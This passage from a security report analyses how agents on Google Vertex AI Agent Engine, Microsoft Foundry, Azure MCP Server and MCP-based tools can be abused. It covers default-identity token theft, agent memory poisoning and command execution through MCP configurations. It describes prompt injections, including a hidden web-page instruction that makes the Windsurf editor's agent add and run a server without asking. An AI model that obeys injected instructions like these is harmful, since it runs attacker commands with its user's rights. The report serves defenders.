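In November 2026, by contrast, AWS changed Harness so that agents on its managed defaults receive the current recommended model and built-in tools, including tools for accessing files and the web and delegating work to other agents. AWS says these defaults can change again. A customer who wants an agent's abilities to stay as they were at the last security review has to list its permitted tools individually.

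## Google Vertex AI Agent Engine: what the default identity could reach

Every agent on Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, now called Agent Runtime, gets a broad identity unless the customer chooses another, whereas an agent on AgentCore got an over-broad role if its developer let AWS's starter toolkit create one. In early 2026, two security companies published studies of how Google's default identity could be abused. Unit 42 used it to read every file in a project's storage and to download software that Google keeps private. XM Cyber, which sells software for finding attack paths, showed that employees with few rights could take it over. Google has since documented the default more fully and recommended alternatives, but has not replaced it.

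### Three projects and one service agent

Google Cloud groups resources such as storage buckets and databases into projects. An agent on Agent Engine involves three of them:

- The customer's own project holds the company's data.
- The tenant project belongs to Google and runs the agent. Each deployed agent has its own.
- The producer project also belongs to Google. It hosts the Agent Engine service, including private container images that the service uses.

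The wholesaler would therefore keep its invoices in a project it controls, while the code that reads them would run in one that Google controls.

A service agent links the three projects. Its full name is the AI Platform Reasoning Engine Service Agent, because Google's programming interface calls a deployed agent a "reasoning engine". Security articles also call it a P4SA, for "per-project, per-product service agent". Each project has one, and Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* confirms that the project's agents share it. If the wholesaler also ran a personnel agent in the same project, both agents would act under one identity.

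Administrators can easily overlook this identity. Google creates it automatically, and the console's permissions page hides Google-granted roles until someone ticks a box to include them. A reviewer who sees only employees and the company's own service accounts on the page may reasonably conclude that the agent has no special access.

### What Unit 42's test agent reached

For *Double Agents*, published at the end of March 2026, Unit 42 researchers built an agent with Google's Agent Development Kit and deployed it in a controlled environment. They gave it a tool that queried the metadata service every time someone called the agent. The reply contained the service agent's access token, which the researchers then used themselves.

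The token let them list every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every file. For the wholesaler, those files could include payroll exports and contracts unrelated to invoices. The storage permissions Unit 42 lists allow reading files but not changing or deleting them.

The token also gave access to private repositories on Google's side, whose names appeared in the deployment's logs. These repositories were in Artifact Registry, Google's storage service for container images. The service agent could open them, although an ordinary customer account could not. The researchers downloaded images that form the core of Agent Engine and found many other restricted images they hadn't known about. Google may have given the service agent read access so that it could fetch the software an agent runs on, but that wouldn't explain why it could see the other images. An attacker could search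 the downloaded code for further flaws.

In the tenant project, the researchers found the files Google had used to build their agent. One file contained the names of internal Google projects and storage buckets.

Unit 42's researchers deployed the malicious agent themselves, so the study measures what an agent's code can reach, not how easily an outsider can get code into an agent. That could happen through a poisoned package or a ready-made agent that a developer deploys without reading. Tricking an agent into fetching a link would be less likely to work than on early AgentCore, because Google's metadata service requires a special header. The header appears in sample code in Google Cloud's June 2026 setup guide.

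### Where the access stopped

The researchers tried to open a restricted bucket whose name they had found in the build files, but Google's systems blocked them. Unit 42 still reasonably counts the name as a sensitive disclosure, though it is much less useful to an attacker than the bucket's contents.

They also obtained no email or documents from Google Workspace, although the token's OAuth scopes covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Scopes limit which Google services a token may be used with. Permissions in Google's Identity and Access Management system (IAM) determine what the account behind the token may do, and to which resources. According to Unit 42, an agent would need both the scopes and the permissions to reach Workspace, and the service agent had no Workspace permissions by default.

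Unit 42 objects that customers could not narrow these scopes. The objection is sound, though the risk is smaller than the inclusion of Gmail suggests. If an administrator later granted the service agent too many permissions, narrow scopes would still limit its access, whereas broad scopes would let the mistake take effect immediately.

The worst outcome would have been an attacker altering the images that Google uses to run other customers' agents. Unit 42 raised this with Google's security team, which confirmed that the service agent cannot alter production images or override the controls that protect them. Unit 42 accepted this answer and doesn't report testing it independently. The study does not show a route from one customer's agent to another customer's data.

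### Agents packaged as pickle files

One of the build files, code.pkl, contained the agent's code. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can run any code when a program loads the file. Python's documentation therefore warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources.

When a developer deploys an agent to Agent Engine that exists only in memory, for example in a notebook, Google's software kit saves it as a pickle file and uploads it to a staging bucket with a list of the packages it needs (Google Cloud, *Deploy an agent*). The platform then builds a container from these files. Anyone who replaces the pickle file before the platform loads it could run their own code under the agent's identity. The change would be hard to spot because a reviewer can't read a pickle file like source code or easily compare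 it with an earlier version.

Unit 42 did not test this attack, which it said was outside the scope of its work. Its researchers opened the file in a contained environment to study its structure. The token they had stolen probably would not have allowed the attack, since the storage permissions they list don't include writing. An attacker would need to get write access to the staging bucket another way, such as through the account of a developer who deploys agents.

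On March 31, 2026, Google Cloud announced a fix for "bucket squatting" in another part of the same software kit, the function that uploads machine-learning models. If a developer didn't name a staging bucket, the kit chose a default name, and an outsider who had already registered a bucket under that name could receive the files. Version 1.165.1 checks who owns the bucket and makes default names random. The flaw concerned models, not agents, but the pickle method also depends on a bucket that nobody else can write to.

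By December 2026, Google let customers avoid pickle files by deploying from source files, a Git repository, a Dockerfile or a finished container image. It still offered the pickle method for interactive development. *Deploying Agents with Inline Source on Vertex AI Agent Engine*, an article on Google's developer forum, calls pickle files unsuitable for production because they lack version control and complicate security reviews.

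### XM Cyber's two routes to a service agent

Unit 42 started with control of an agent. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), earlier work from XM Cyber, describes two ways an insider might get that control, one through Agent Engine and one through a related service.

The first route requires permission to update an existing agent. The researchers added hidden code to a currency conversion tool, which gave them control of the machine running the agent the next time someone used the tool. They could then obtain the service agent's token. They needed no storage rights in the target project, because Agent Engine accepted any public staging bucket, regardless of which Google Cloud account owned it.

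Shparaga and Hasson report that, beyond storage access, the token allowed its holder to read and update chat sessions and perform any operation on the agents' memories. Someone at the wholesaler who maintained the invoice agent could therefore read what employees had told the personnel agent. They emphasize reading, but the same permissions would also let an attacker plant a false memory.

The second route uses Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading machine-learning work across a cluster of computers. Google's Vertex AI Viewer role is meant to be read-only. But when people with this role opened a Ray cluster in Google's console, they saw a link to a command shell on its main machine, where they had full administrator rights. They could then take the token of another service agent, which could read and write storage buckets, as well as tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

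This service agent's role included permission to obtain access tokens for other service accounts, which could have given access to much more of the project. Google blocked those requests because the stolen token lacked the necessary scope. Unit 42's token, by contrast, had the scopes for Workspace but not the permissions.

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but forwarded their report to the product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Google's release notes from March 31 to November 23, 2026 list no fix for either route. A company with Ray clusters should therefore assume that anyone with the Viewer role can control them, unless its own test shows otherwise. Shparaga and Hasson recommend giving access to Ray clusters only to people who need their computing power, and tightly restricting who may update agents.

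### Whether a documented default is a vulnerability

Google's answer is defensible. The code on Agent Engine ran under the identity that the platform had assigned to it, and nobody bypassed a permission check. Reading the metadata service is also normal for an agent. In June 2026, Google's setup guide told customers with custom containers to deploy a small agent that queried it. Customers could also choose a different identity, and by May 2025 Google had documented the roles and permissions of Vertex AI's service agents in the Chinese edition of its access guide, *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*.

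Shparaga and Hasson call both their findings "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone with few rights gets a more powerful program to act for them. Their test is whether an action gives a person rights they didn't need to perform it. For example, updating an agent doesn't require the right to read the company's files, but it gave the person that right.

Google applies a similar test to accounts that customers create. To deploy an agent under such an account, a developer must hold a role that permits the use of that particular account. This prevents developers from using the rights of a more powerful account, as they could with AgentCore's custom interpreters. Shparaga and Hasson found that people with permission only to update an agent could gain more rights through the default service agent. It is hard to see why an identity supplied by Google should get less protection than one the customer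 made.

The argument from documentation is also weaker than it looks. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and service agents, which suggests the earlier text wasn't clear enough about this. Unit 42 adds that people can read about a behavior and still miss its security implications. That seems especially likely for an identity that customers never chose and the console hides by default.

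Agent Engine's default is a poor design choice, but a careful customer could discover and change it. The Ray shell, by contrast, is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, because a customer granting a role called "Viewer" would not expect it to include administrator rights on a machine.

When a provider accepts that something is a vulnerability, it usually changes the service for every customer, whereas calling it intended behavior leaves each customer to find the setting and change it. Google may have a practical reason for leaving the default alone, since existing agents may depend on it to read files and could fail if Google narrowed it. But Google could avoid that problem by changing the default only for new agents.

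OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies Unit 42's study as an incident that directly led to harm. This classification, which an AI system wrote, is wrong because the researchers used their own test agent and their report describes no customer who lost data.

### Replacing the default identity

Google's main advice to Unit 42 was to "bring your own service account", meaning an account that the customer creates and controls. According to Google's setup guide, this takes four steps:

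1. Create a service account and give it the Agent Platform User role, which it will probably need to run an agent.
2. Add any other roles that the agent's code needs, such as read access to one storage bucket.
3. Give the person deploying the agent the Service Account User role on the new account.
4. Name the account in the deployment settings.

An account from another project needs additional setup. An administrator must make sure no organization policy blocks its use across projects, let Google's platform service agent create tokens for it, and grant it roles in the project where the agent will run.

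The second step is the hardest because an agent chooses its actions as it runs. The agent may fail months later on an unusual invoice if the wholesaler grants too few permissions, but granting too many may leave the new account little safer than the old one. The role in the first step also needs checking. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that access granted at project level applies to every resource in the project, so the invoice agent's new account may still have access to other agents.

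A custom account limits what an attacker can do with the agent's token, although malicious code can still take it. In Unit 42's test, a customer's account could not open Google's private image repositories, so replacing the service agent should also protect Google's own code.

Google now recommends Agent Identity instead, which gives each agent its own identity. By default, that identity can write logs, call models, and access only the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* explains that the identity's tokens work only with a certificate issued to that agent, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. This would have stopped Unit 42 from using the token outside the agent. Malicious code could still make requests from inside the agent, but only with that agent's permissions.

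In April 2026, an earlier version of Google Cloud's guide *Agent identity* still recommended this option only for test environments. Google didn't make it generally available until April 22, about three weeks after Unit 42 published its study. Permissions also need maintenance when an agent is replaced. If the wholesaler deletes its invoice agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent gets a new identity without the old one's added permissions. The old permissions remain until somebody removes them.

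Google has not announced a change to the default identity. In April, June and August 2026, its setup guide recommended Agent Identity but also said that agents use the shared service agent by default. The release notes through November 23 mention no change, and the deployment guide of December 1 still lists the choice of identity as optional. Google could have narrowed the service agent's role without changing the default, so a company that still uses the service agent should check the role's current permissions.

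## Microsoft Azure AI Foundry and Azure MCP Server: flaws the customer cannot inspect

In April and May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two serious flaws in Azure AI Foundry, now Microsoft Foundry. Both were inside the hosted service, Microsoft had fixed them by the time it announced them, and the public records describe each in a single sentence. Customers therefore could not check these flaws the way a company on AgentCore or Agent Engine can, by reading the role its agent runs under and repeating the researchers' tests. In March, Microsoft had disclosed a flaw in Azure MCP Server, which customers can install themselves. The public record for that flaw gives the affected versions, the fix and an outline of the attack, but at least one security vendor has confused it with a different flaw.

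### What the Foundry records disclose

Microsoft published CVE-2026-32213 on April 2. According to CIRCL's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the official record, improper authorization in Foundry "allows an unauthorized attacker to elevate privileges over a network". Nothing in that description lets a Foundry customer conclude that it was unaffected. CVE-2026-35435 followed on May 7. Its description, which CIRCL reproduces under the same title, is almost identical, but it gives the cause as improper access control and places the fault in "M365 published agents", presumably agents that customers have published to Microsoft 365. If so, a customer that has published no agents there can reasonably assume that the second flaw did not affect it.

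| | CVE-2026-32213 | CVE-2026-35435 |
|---|---|---|
| Public since | April 2, 2026 | May 7, 2026 |
| Microsoft's CVSS score | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| NVD's CVSS score | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Affected versions | "-" | "-" |
| Known exploitation | None | None |

Each flaw has one score of 10, but the two scores come from different organizations. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, often publishes its own score alongside the vendor's. For the May flaw, Microsoft counted only a loss of confidentiality, while NVD assumed that an attacker could also change data and interrupt the service. Microsoft is more likely to be right because it has seen the flaw, though "elevation of privilege" is an odd title for a flaw that only lets someone read data. The record doesn't show whether an attacker could only leak the wholesaler's supplier prices or could also alter bank details.

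The evidence on past misuse is also thin. Microsoft's advisory on the May flaw, *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, lists "Exploited: No" but includes no explanation of how Microsoft checked. STAR Labs' *Azure AI Foundry* (2026) shows the same status for the April flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of either flaw, but it did so within two days of publication and presumably from public evidence, since an outside agency can't normally search the logs of Microsoft's service.

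A customer can therefore learn that the flaws existed, that an attacker needed no account, and that Microsoft has closed them. It can't learn when either flaw first appeared, when Microsoft fixed it, which customers it exposed, or how far back Microsoft looked for misuse. The dates on which Microsoft reserved the CVE numbers don't help date the flaws, because Microsoft seems to reserve numbers in batches. It reserved CVE-2026-32213 in the same millisecond as CVE-2026-32211.

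Automated tools can misread such records. The CVE record for the May flaw marks Foundry as affected and gives no fixed version, but Microsoft's advisory marks it as fixed. In October, five months after the fix, a widely used forecasting system still estimated about a 1% chance that the flaw would be exploited within 30 days. People make similar mistakes. *Azure AI Foundry Privilege Escalation (CVE-2026-32213)*, a third-party advisory, urges readers to apply Microsoft's security update immediately, but customers have no update to apply.

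### Why Microsoft publishes records without a patch

Cloud providers used to not disclose flaws they could fix themselves. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explained that the company assigned CVE numbers to cloud flaws when it needed to tell customers to take a specific action. Microsoft changed this policy in June 2024. Its *Toward greater transparency* (2024) promised a CVE for every critical flaw in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to act. New CVE program rules had encouraged this change by recommending disclosure of any flaw that could cause significant harm.

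Microsoft deserves some credit for this policy. Unlike AWS customers affected by the AgentCore DNS channel, which never got a CVE number, Microsoft's customers at least know there is a flaw to ask about. They may have many to ask about, because Microsoft published eight critical cloud advisories on one day in May 2026, five of them with a score of 10, according to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2026).

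Microsoft also lets customers filter out advisories that require no action. This suits a team that only installs updates, but someone should still read the advisories about services the company uses. "Requires no customer action to resolve" means that the customer doesn't have to fix the flaw. The customer may still need to change a password that an attacker could have read before the flaw was fixed.

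### The Azure SRE Agent: a similar record with a researcher's account

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft agent that investigates and repairs faults in a customer's cloud systems. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. The official record of CVE-2026-32173, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is as short as the Foundry records. It lists improper authentication as the cause. Microsoft scored the flaw 8.6, the same as the May flaw in Foundry, with the same rating on every factor behind the score. But in this case the researcher who found the flaw explained what it exposed.

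Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave AI found that Azure SRE Agent streamed its activity through a central hub. The hub required a valid login token but accepted one from any organization that used Microsoft's login system, without checking whether the caller belonged to the organization that owned the agent. According to Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026), an outsider who connected could read users' prompts, the agent's replies and reasoning, and every command with its output. In Enclave's own test environment, the output included deployment credentials for live web applications.

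The official record describes all this only as "disclose information over a network". CVSS rates the flaw, not what an agent's credentials could give access to. The comparison shows how much a score of 8.6 and a one-sentence description can leave out, though it doesn't show that the May flaw in Foundry was equally bad.

Microsoft fixed the hub on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. But Tsarimi wrote that victims had no way to detect an eavesdropper or investigate afterwards. He advised organizations that had used the preview version to treat that whole period as potentially exposed and to review any credentials that had passed through the agent. His advice is sound because customers had no record of the connection to check.

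Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same agent on August 6. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the record for CVE-2026-62830, lists missing authorization as the cause and a severity score of 9.9. The attacker needed some existing access, and the scoring data lists an official fix as available. At its 2026 Ignite conference, Microsoft gave the agent its own identity and the ability to investigate problems on AWS and Google Cloud, according to the company's *azure sre agent* page. A separate identity makes the agent's actions easier to trace and limit, but access to more clouds would make another eavesdropping flaw more damaging.

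### CVE-2026-26118: a token sent to the wrong address

Azure MCP Server lets an agent manage Azure through MCP. For example, a developer can ask the agent to list storage accounts or start a virtual machine. The server had 276 tools for 57 Azure services when Microsoft released version 2.0 in April 2026 (Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026)).

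The server can act under a managed identity, Azure's version of an execution role. Azure manages the account and issues temporary tokens for it, so developers don't have to store a password. As on AgentCore, any program on an Azure virtual machine can get these tokens from the metadata service (Guardz, *Exploiting Azure Managed Identity Tokens from IMDS*).

GCVE's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's full advisory on CVE-2026-26118. Some of the server's tools expected the name of an Azure resource, but an attacker who could talk to the agent could supply a web address instead. The server then sent a request to that address, possibly with its own identity token attached. This is server-side request forgery, but unlike in the AgentCore case, the server could send its token directly to the attacker, so stricter rules for the metadata service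 would not have helped.

A thief with the token gets the permissions of the managed identity and nothing more. Microsoft scored the flaw 8.8, reported no known exploitation, and credited Daniel Santos, one of its own employees, so its advisory is the closest thing to a discoverer's account. Unlike with the Foundry flaws, customers have to install the fix themselves. The affected versions are in a second copy of the record at GCVE:

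| Release line | Package sources | Affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | npm, NuGet | 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.0.2 | 1.0.2 |
| 2.0 preview | npm, NuGet, PyPI | 2.0.0-beta.1 to beta.16 | 2.0.0-beta.17 |

The fixes have been available since March 10, 2026, but a company that pinned an older version is still vulnerable. NVD's version data is less precise than Microsoft's and lists every version before 2.0.0 as vulnerable, including the repaired 1.0.2, so a scanner that uses it may raise a false alarm.

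In its record, Microsoft specifies an "authorized attacker" with low privileges. Someone without those privileges might get around that condition by sending an invoice with hidden text that causes the model to pass the sender's address to a tool. This is an inference from how agents work, and Microsoft describes no such attack.

### How a separate flaw became "unauthenticated takeover"

*Azure MCP Server*, an article by PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP tools, describes CVE-2026-26118 as a flaw that lets an unauthenticated attacker run code and take over a customer's entire Azure environment. This account comes from Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026), in which the researcher Ariel Simon describes a real flaw in the same product but gives no CVE number.

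Simon examined a tool that ran Azure's command-line program on the server. He showed that a caller could use it to place a file on the machine, run code and steal the server's credentials. When the server ran remotely, it required no login, and all callers acted under one shared identity. After his report, Microsoft removed the tool and the remote connection. It later added a new remote connection that requires a login and uses the caller's permissions. Simon considers the latest version safe.

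Simon's flaw and CVE-2026-26118 are probably separate, because they differ in cause, in the access an attacker needs and in the person credited. A sample link in his article carries dates from August 2025, which suggests that he was testing long before Microsoft's March advisory. PolicyLayer noticed that Microsoft's record lists low privileges as required while Simon's attack needed none, but called this a "classification ambiguity", which is a less likely explanation than two flaws.

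| Claim about CVE-2026-26118 | What Microsoft's record supports |
|---|---|
| An attacker could steal the server's identity token | Supported |
| The attacker needed no login | Contradicted: the attacker needed low privileges |
| The attacker could run code on the server | Not supported: Token Security showed this for the other flaw |
| The attacker could take over the whole Azure environment | Only as far as the managed identity's permissions allowed |

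Because of this mistake, a company that runs the server only on developers' own machines might decide that the unauthenticated network connection in PolicyLayer's account is irrelevant to it and skip the update. But according to Microsoft's description, an attacker only needs to be able to reach the agent.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Azure MCP AzureCliService Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in azure-cli-mcp that lets an outsider run code without logging in. The Initiative, which coordinates reports from independent researchers, scored the flaw 9.8, while Microsoft had rated it only "Moderate". It probably differs from Simon's, since he concluded that command injection was impossible in the tool he studied. The Initiative published the advisory on March 24, 2026, more than six months after reporting the flaw to Microsoft. The advisory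 lists neither a CVE number nor a fix, so anyone using the component should ask Microsoft about its status before exposing it to a network.

CVE-2026-32211 also has "Azure MCP Server" in its title, but MITRE's *Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the affected product as Azure Web Apps, a hosted service. A critical function lacked a login check, and Microsoft scored the flaw 9.1. Only Microsoft could fix it, and the record lists an official fix. STAR Labs' *Azure MCP Server* lists the flaw as not exploited. A customer who searches for "Azure MCP Server" will therefore find one CVE that requires an update and this one, which doesn't.

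### What customers can do without a patch

The most useful precaution is to limit the managed identity's permissions before anyone finds a flaw. If the wholesaler's MCP server can read only one storage container, a thief with its token can read only that container. Version 2.0 can also act with the permissions of the signed-in user, which suits a developer working interactively. The invoice agent runs at dawn with no user signed in, so it needs its own managed identity with few permissions. Limiting those permissions protects the systems around an agent, but it may not protect the prompts and files that Foundry holds.

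Logs are most useful when customers keep their own copy. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the financial infrastructure operator SIX Group, told Network World that customers need to know who connected to an agent, which conversations they opened, what commands ran and what came back. He wants them to be able to export logs of this activity to their own monitoring system. Exporting logs wouldn't have revealed the SRE Agent eavesdropper, because the provider never recorded the eavesdropping for customers. Customers should also collect logs from the storage accounts, databases and business software that the agent can reach, where a thief would have to use any stolen credentials.

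For the remaining gaps, the customer has to ask the provider. A general question about whether the service is secure will get a general answer, so it's better to ask about one CVE at a time:

- On what dates did the flaw become reachable, and when did the fix take effect in our region?
- Did it expose our organization or any of our agents, and what data could an attacker have read or changed?
- Which logs did you search for misuse, and how far back do they go?
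- Does the service now check that each caller belongs to our organization and may use that particular agent?

Microsoft may decline to answer some of these questions, and a small wholesaler has little leverage. If the wholesaler can't get dates, it should assume that the flaw exposed any credentials the affected agent handled before the fix, and replace them.

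## How MCP starts local servers, and the dispute over who must make it safe

In April 2026, the application security company OX Security showed that outsiders could run commands on the machines behind a number of AI products. It traced the problem to the way the official MCP software kits start local servers. Anthropic answered that this was expected behavior, whereas Microsoft accepted that the holes in Foundry were flaws and closed them for every customer at once. The makers of several products have fixed their own part of the problem, but no fix covers every product, and people still disagree about whether the kits should change as well.

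### From a configuration entry to a running program

An application that uses a local MCP server keeps a configuration entry for it. The entry names a command, which is the program to run, and the arguments to pass to it. For the wholesaler's mailbox program, the command might be "python" and the argument the name of the file that holds the program's code. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the current chapter on this transport, describes roughly these steps:

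1. The application starts the command as a new process on its own machine.
2. It connects to the process's standard input and output, the text channels that programs normally have.
3. The two programs exchange messages, one per line. Servers built for versions before July 2026 still expect the old handshake first, in which each side states its version and features. An application that supports them should send a discovery request and fall back to the handshake if the server doesn't understand it.
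4. To finish, the application closes the input channel, and it ends the process by force if the process doesn't exit.

The application finds out whether it has started an MCP server only in step 3, after the command has run. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a technical article by OX Security, gives the example of a command that deletes files. The application reports an error because no server answered, but the files are already gone. Any check on the command therefore has to happen before step 1, before the two programs exchange any messages.

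The first Model Context Protocol specification, from November 2024, already had the application launch the server. Model Context Protocol (2025), the version in force when OX published its research, advised applications to support STDIO "whenever possible". Cantina shows that the command is a plain text field in the official Python SDK, so it can name any program on the machine.

This is not a problem when a developer writes the entry herself, because the application only runs a command she could already run in a terminal. It becomes a problem when someone with fewer rights can change the entry, such as a visitor to a web form or the publisher of a marketplace listing. A language model can also change it after reading a malicious document. Penligent identifies the danger as this flow of data from untrusted content to the function that starts processes.

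Suppose the wholesaler builds an internal web page where staff can add tools to the invoice agent by pasting in a configuration. Anyone who can open the page can then run any program on the agent's server, with the agent's rights. They don't need to trick the model, because the model plays no part in starting the MCP server.

### What OX Security tested

The research began in November 2025 with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that has a form for adding a local MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any command typed into the form ran on the server, even though the supposed MCP server then failed to start. The researchers first blamed a connector made by LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and then found that the connector passed the command to Anthropic's original code. They looked for the same pattern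 in other products, reported more than 30 cases to their makers, and published the research on April 15, 2026.

Most of the cases resemble GPT Researcher's form. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building agents, gave anyone who asked a session token, which was enough to add a local server. The researchers counted 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. They reported the problem on January 11, 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on March 18.

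Letta and DocsGPT, two platforms for building agents, had a less visible version of this problem. Their web forms offered only remote MCP servers, but the software behind the forms still accepted a STDIO entry if someone altered the request. OX used this to run commands on Letta's production servers. Hiding an option on a web page doesn't disable it, a long-known problem that isn't specific to MCP.

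In CVE-2026-30615, the model itself changed the configuration. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, let the agent write to the file that lists the editor's MCP servers. In the researchers' test, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from an attacker's website. When Windsurf then read the site, it received different content with a hidden instruction, added a new server to the file and ran its command without asking. The researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, which slightly overstates it because the victim first had to bring the prompt to Windsurf, but the user never got a chance to refuse the change.

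Other editors required user interaction first. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists both Windsurf and Cursor under zero-click attacks, but later on the same page describes Windsurf as the only editor that needed no user interaction. The second statement agrees with the company's detailed advisory. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, GitHub Copilot showed an explicit warning.

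The researchers also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 marketplaces for MCP servers. Nine accepted it, and only GitHub's registry blocked it. The test shows weak review, but some of the nine might have rejected working malware, and it doesn't measure how many people would have installed the entry. It also has little to do with how STDIO works, because a server that people knowingly install runs its author's code however carefully the application checks the launch command.

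The table lists the CVEs in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*. The status column also draws on the company's main post and on VentureBeat's May 1, 2026 article, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

| Product | CVE | How an outsider could set the command | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Form without login, or a hostile web page that the user opens | None listed |
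| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Form, after login | Version 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Form without login | None listed |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Form, after login | None listed; affects versions up to 4.10.0 |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Form without login | None listed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Form, after login | Fixed |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Request over the network | None listed |
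| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Form without login | None listed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Around a list of allowed commands | Warning only, from 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Around a list of allowed commands | Fixed |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered request | Fixed |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Instruction hidden in a web page | None listed |

Bisheng required a login, but anyone could register an account, so the requirement gave little protection. Running a tool only on one's own computer isn't a full defense either. With GPT Researcher, a web page opened in the user's browser could trigger the command.

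The published lists contain errors that could mislead anyone checking them against installed software. OX's main post gives Jaaz the CVE number that belongs to Bisheng. The advisory lists Flowise versions above 3.1.0 as affected, but the affected versions are probably those below 3.1.0. It gives no CVE number for LangFlow or Letta. Letta has fixed its website, while VentureBeat described LangFlow as only partly patched. Maintainers may have fixed more of these products since, so it is worth checking the release notes for any product in use.

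### Where the three large figures come from

Most news coverage led with three numbers: 150 million downloads, 7,000 public servers and 200,000 vulnerable instances. OX's main post gives all three without explaining how the company reached them.

The download page for OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* attributes the 150 million downloads to the MCP kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* describes the figure as the total for affected packages on the public Python and JavaScript indexes, and calls it plausible but unverified. Either way, automated downloads inflate the number. It also includes developers who use a kit to write a server, or whose application only starts one fixed command. A stranger can't choose the command in either case.

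The 7,000 figure comes closest to a measurement because, according to VentureBeat, the researchers scanned for servers on public internet addresses with STDIO active. STDIO messages don't travel over a network, so these are presumably internet-facing applications that can start local servers. That is a reason to examine them more closely, but the scan doesn't show how many would let a visitor choose the command.

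VentureBeat reports that OX extrapolated the 200,000 figure from the 7,000 servers it found, but doesn't explain the ratio of about 29 instances to each server. Nearly all of the 200,000 are therefore machines the researchers never saw. If those machines are not on public addresses, they are also harder to attack. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* turns the estimate into more than 200,000 public servers "potentially exposed", and VentureBeat's own article ends by crediting OX with having "documented" 200,000.

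The demonstrated part is much smaller but better supported. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers and showed the same kind of weakness in many open-source products. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), that the exploit allowed them "to take over thousands of public servers". They describe live tests on only six platforms, so the sentence is better read as a claim about what they could have done.

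### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic has said little in public. According to VentureBeat, the only word the company put on the record was "expected", and the fuller position, that STDIO is a secure default and developers must clean their inputs, is OX's paraphrase. ITPro published a longer statement that Anthropic sent to OX, in which the company says this is not a valid vulnerability because an attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change".

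That is a fair answer for editors that prompt the user before changing their configuration, but it doesn't fit the other cases. The owner of a LangFlow server gets no permission prompt when a stranger submits the form, and Windsurf's user didn't get one either. Anthropic may have been replying to one particular report about an editor, in which case the press has applied its answer to products it wasn't about.

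Other developers took the same view. In replies reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain said the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP, another framework, pointed out that the specification calls for it to start a process. Google called the behavior of its Gemini command-line tool a known issue with no fix planned soon. According to OX's advisory, some vendors replied that they run the commands inside a sandbox. The researchers accept that this keeps an attacker away from other customers' data, but say the attacker still gets free computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

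### Who should check the command?

The best argument for Anthropic's position is that only the application can track where a command came from. A kit receives a program name and some arguments, and the text is the same whether a developer wrote it last year or a stranger submitted it a second ago. Ordinary functions for starting programs, in Python and most other languages, also run whatever they receive.

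By the same argument, "sanitizing" is the wrong word for the remedy. Sanitizing removes dangerous characters from data that should have been harmless. Here the whole entry is a command, and if a stranger chose it, cleaning it won't make it the developer's choice.

OX replied, according to ITPro, that "developers are not security engineers" and will keep making the same mistake. Earlier reports are good evidence for this. OX's advisory lists related flaws in LibreChat, WeKnora and Cursor that other researchers had separately reported before the disclosure. The list also includes CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own debugging tool. If the protocol's maintainers can get this wrong, reminding other developers to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

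But the number of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects the researchers examined and found safe. Some projects on OX's list are connectors that pass a command along, and whether they are dangerous depends on who supplies the command. Smimite, whose team maintains an MCP server, thinks the finding is narrower than its headline and concerns applications that start servers from untrusted settings. A company that publishes an MCP server but doesn't start any wouldn't have this problem.

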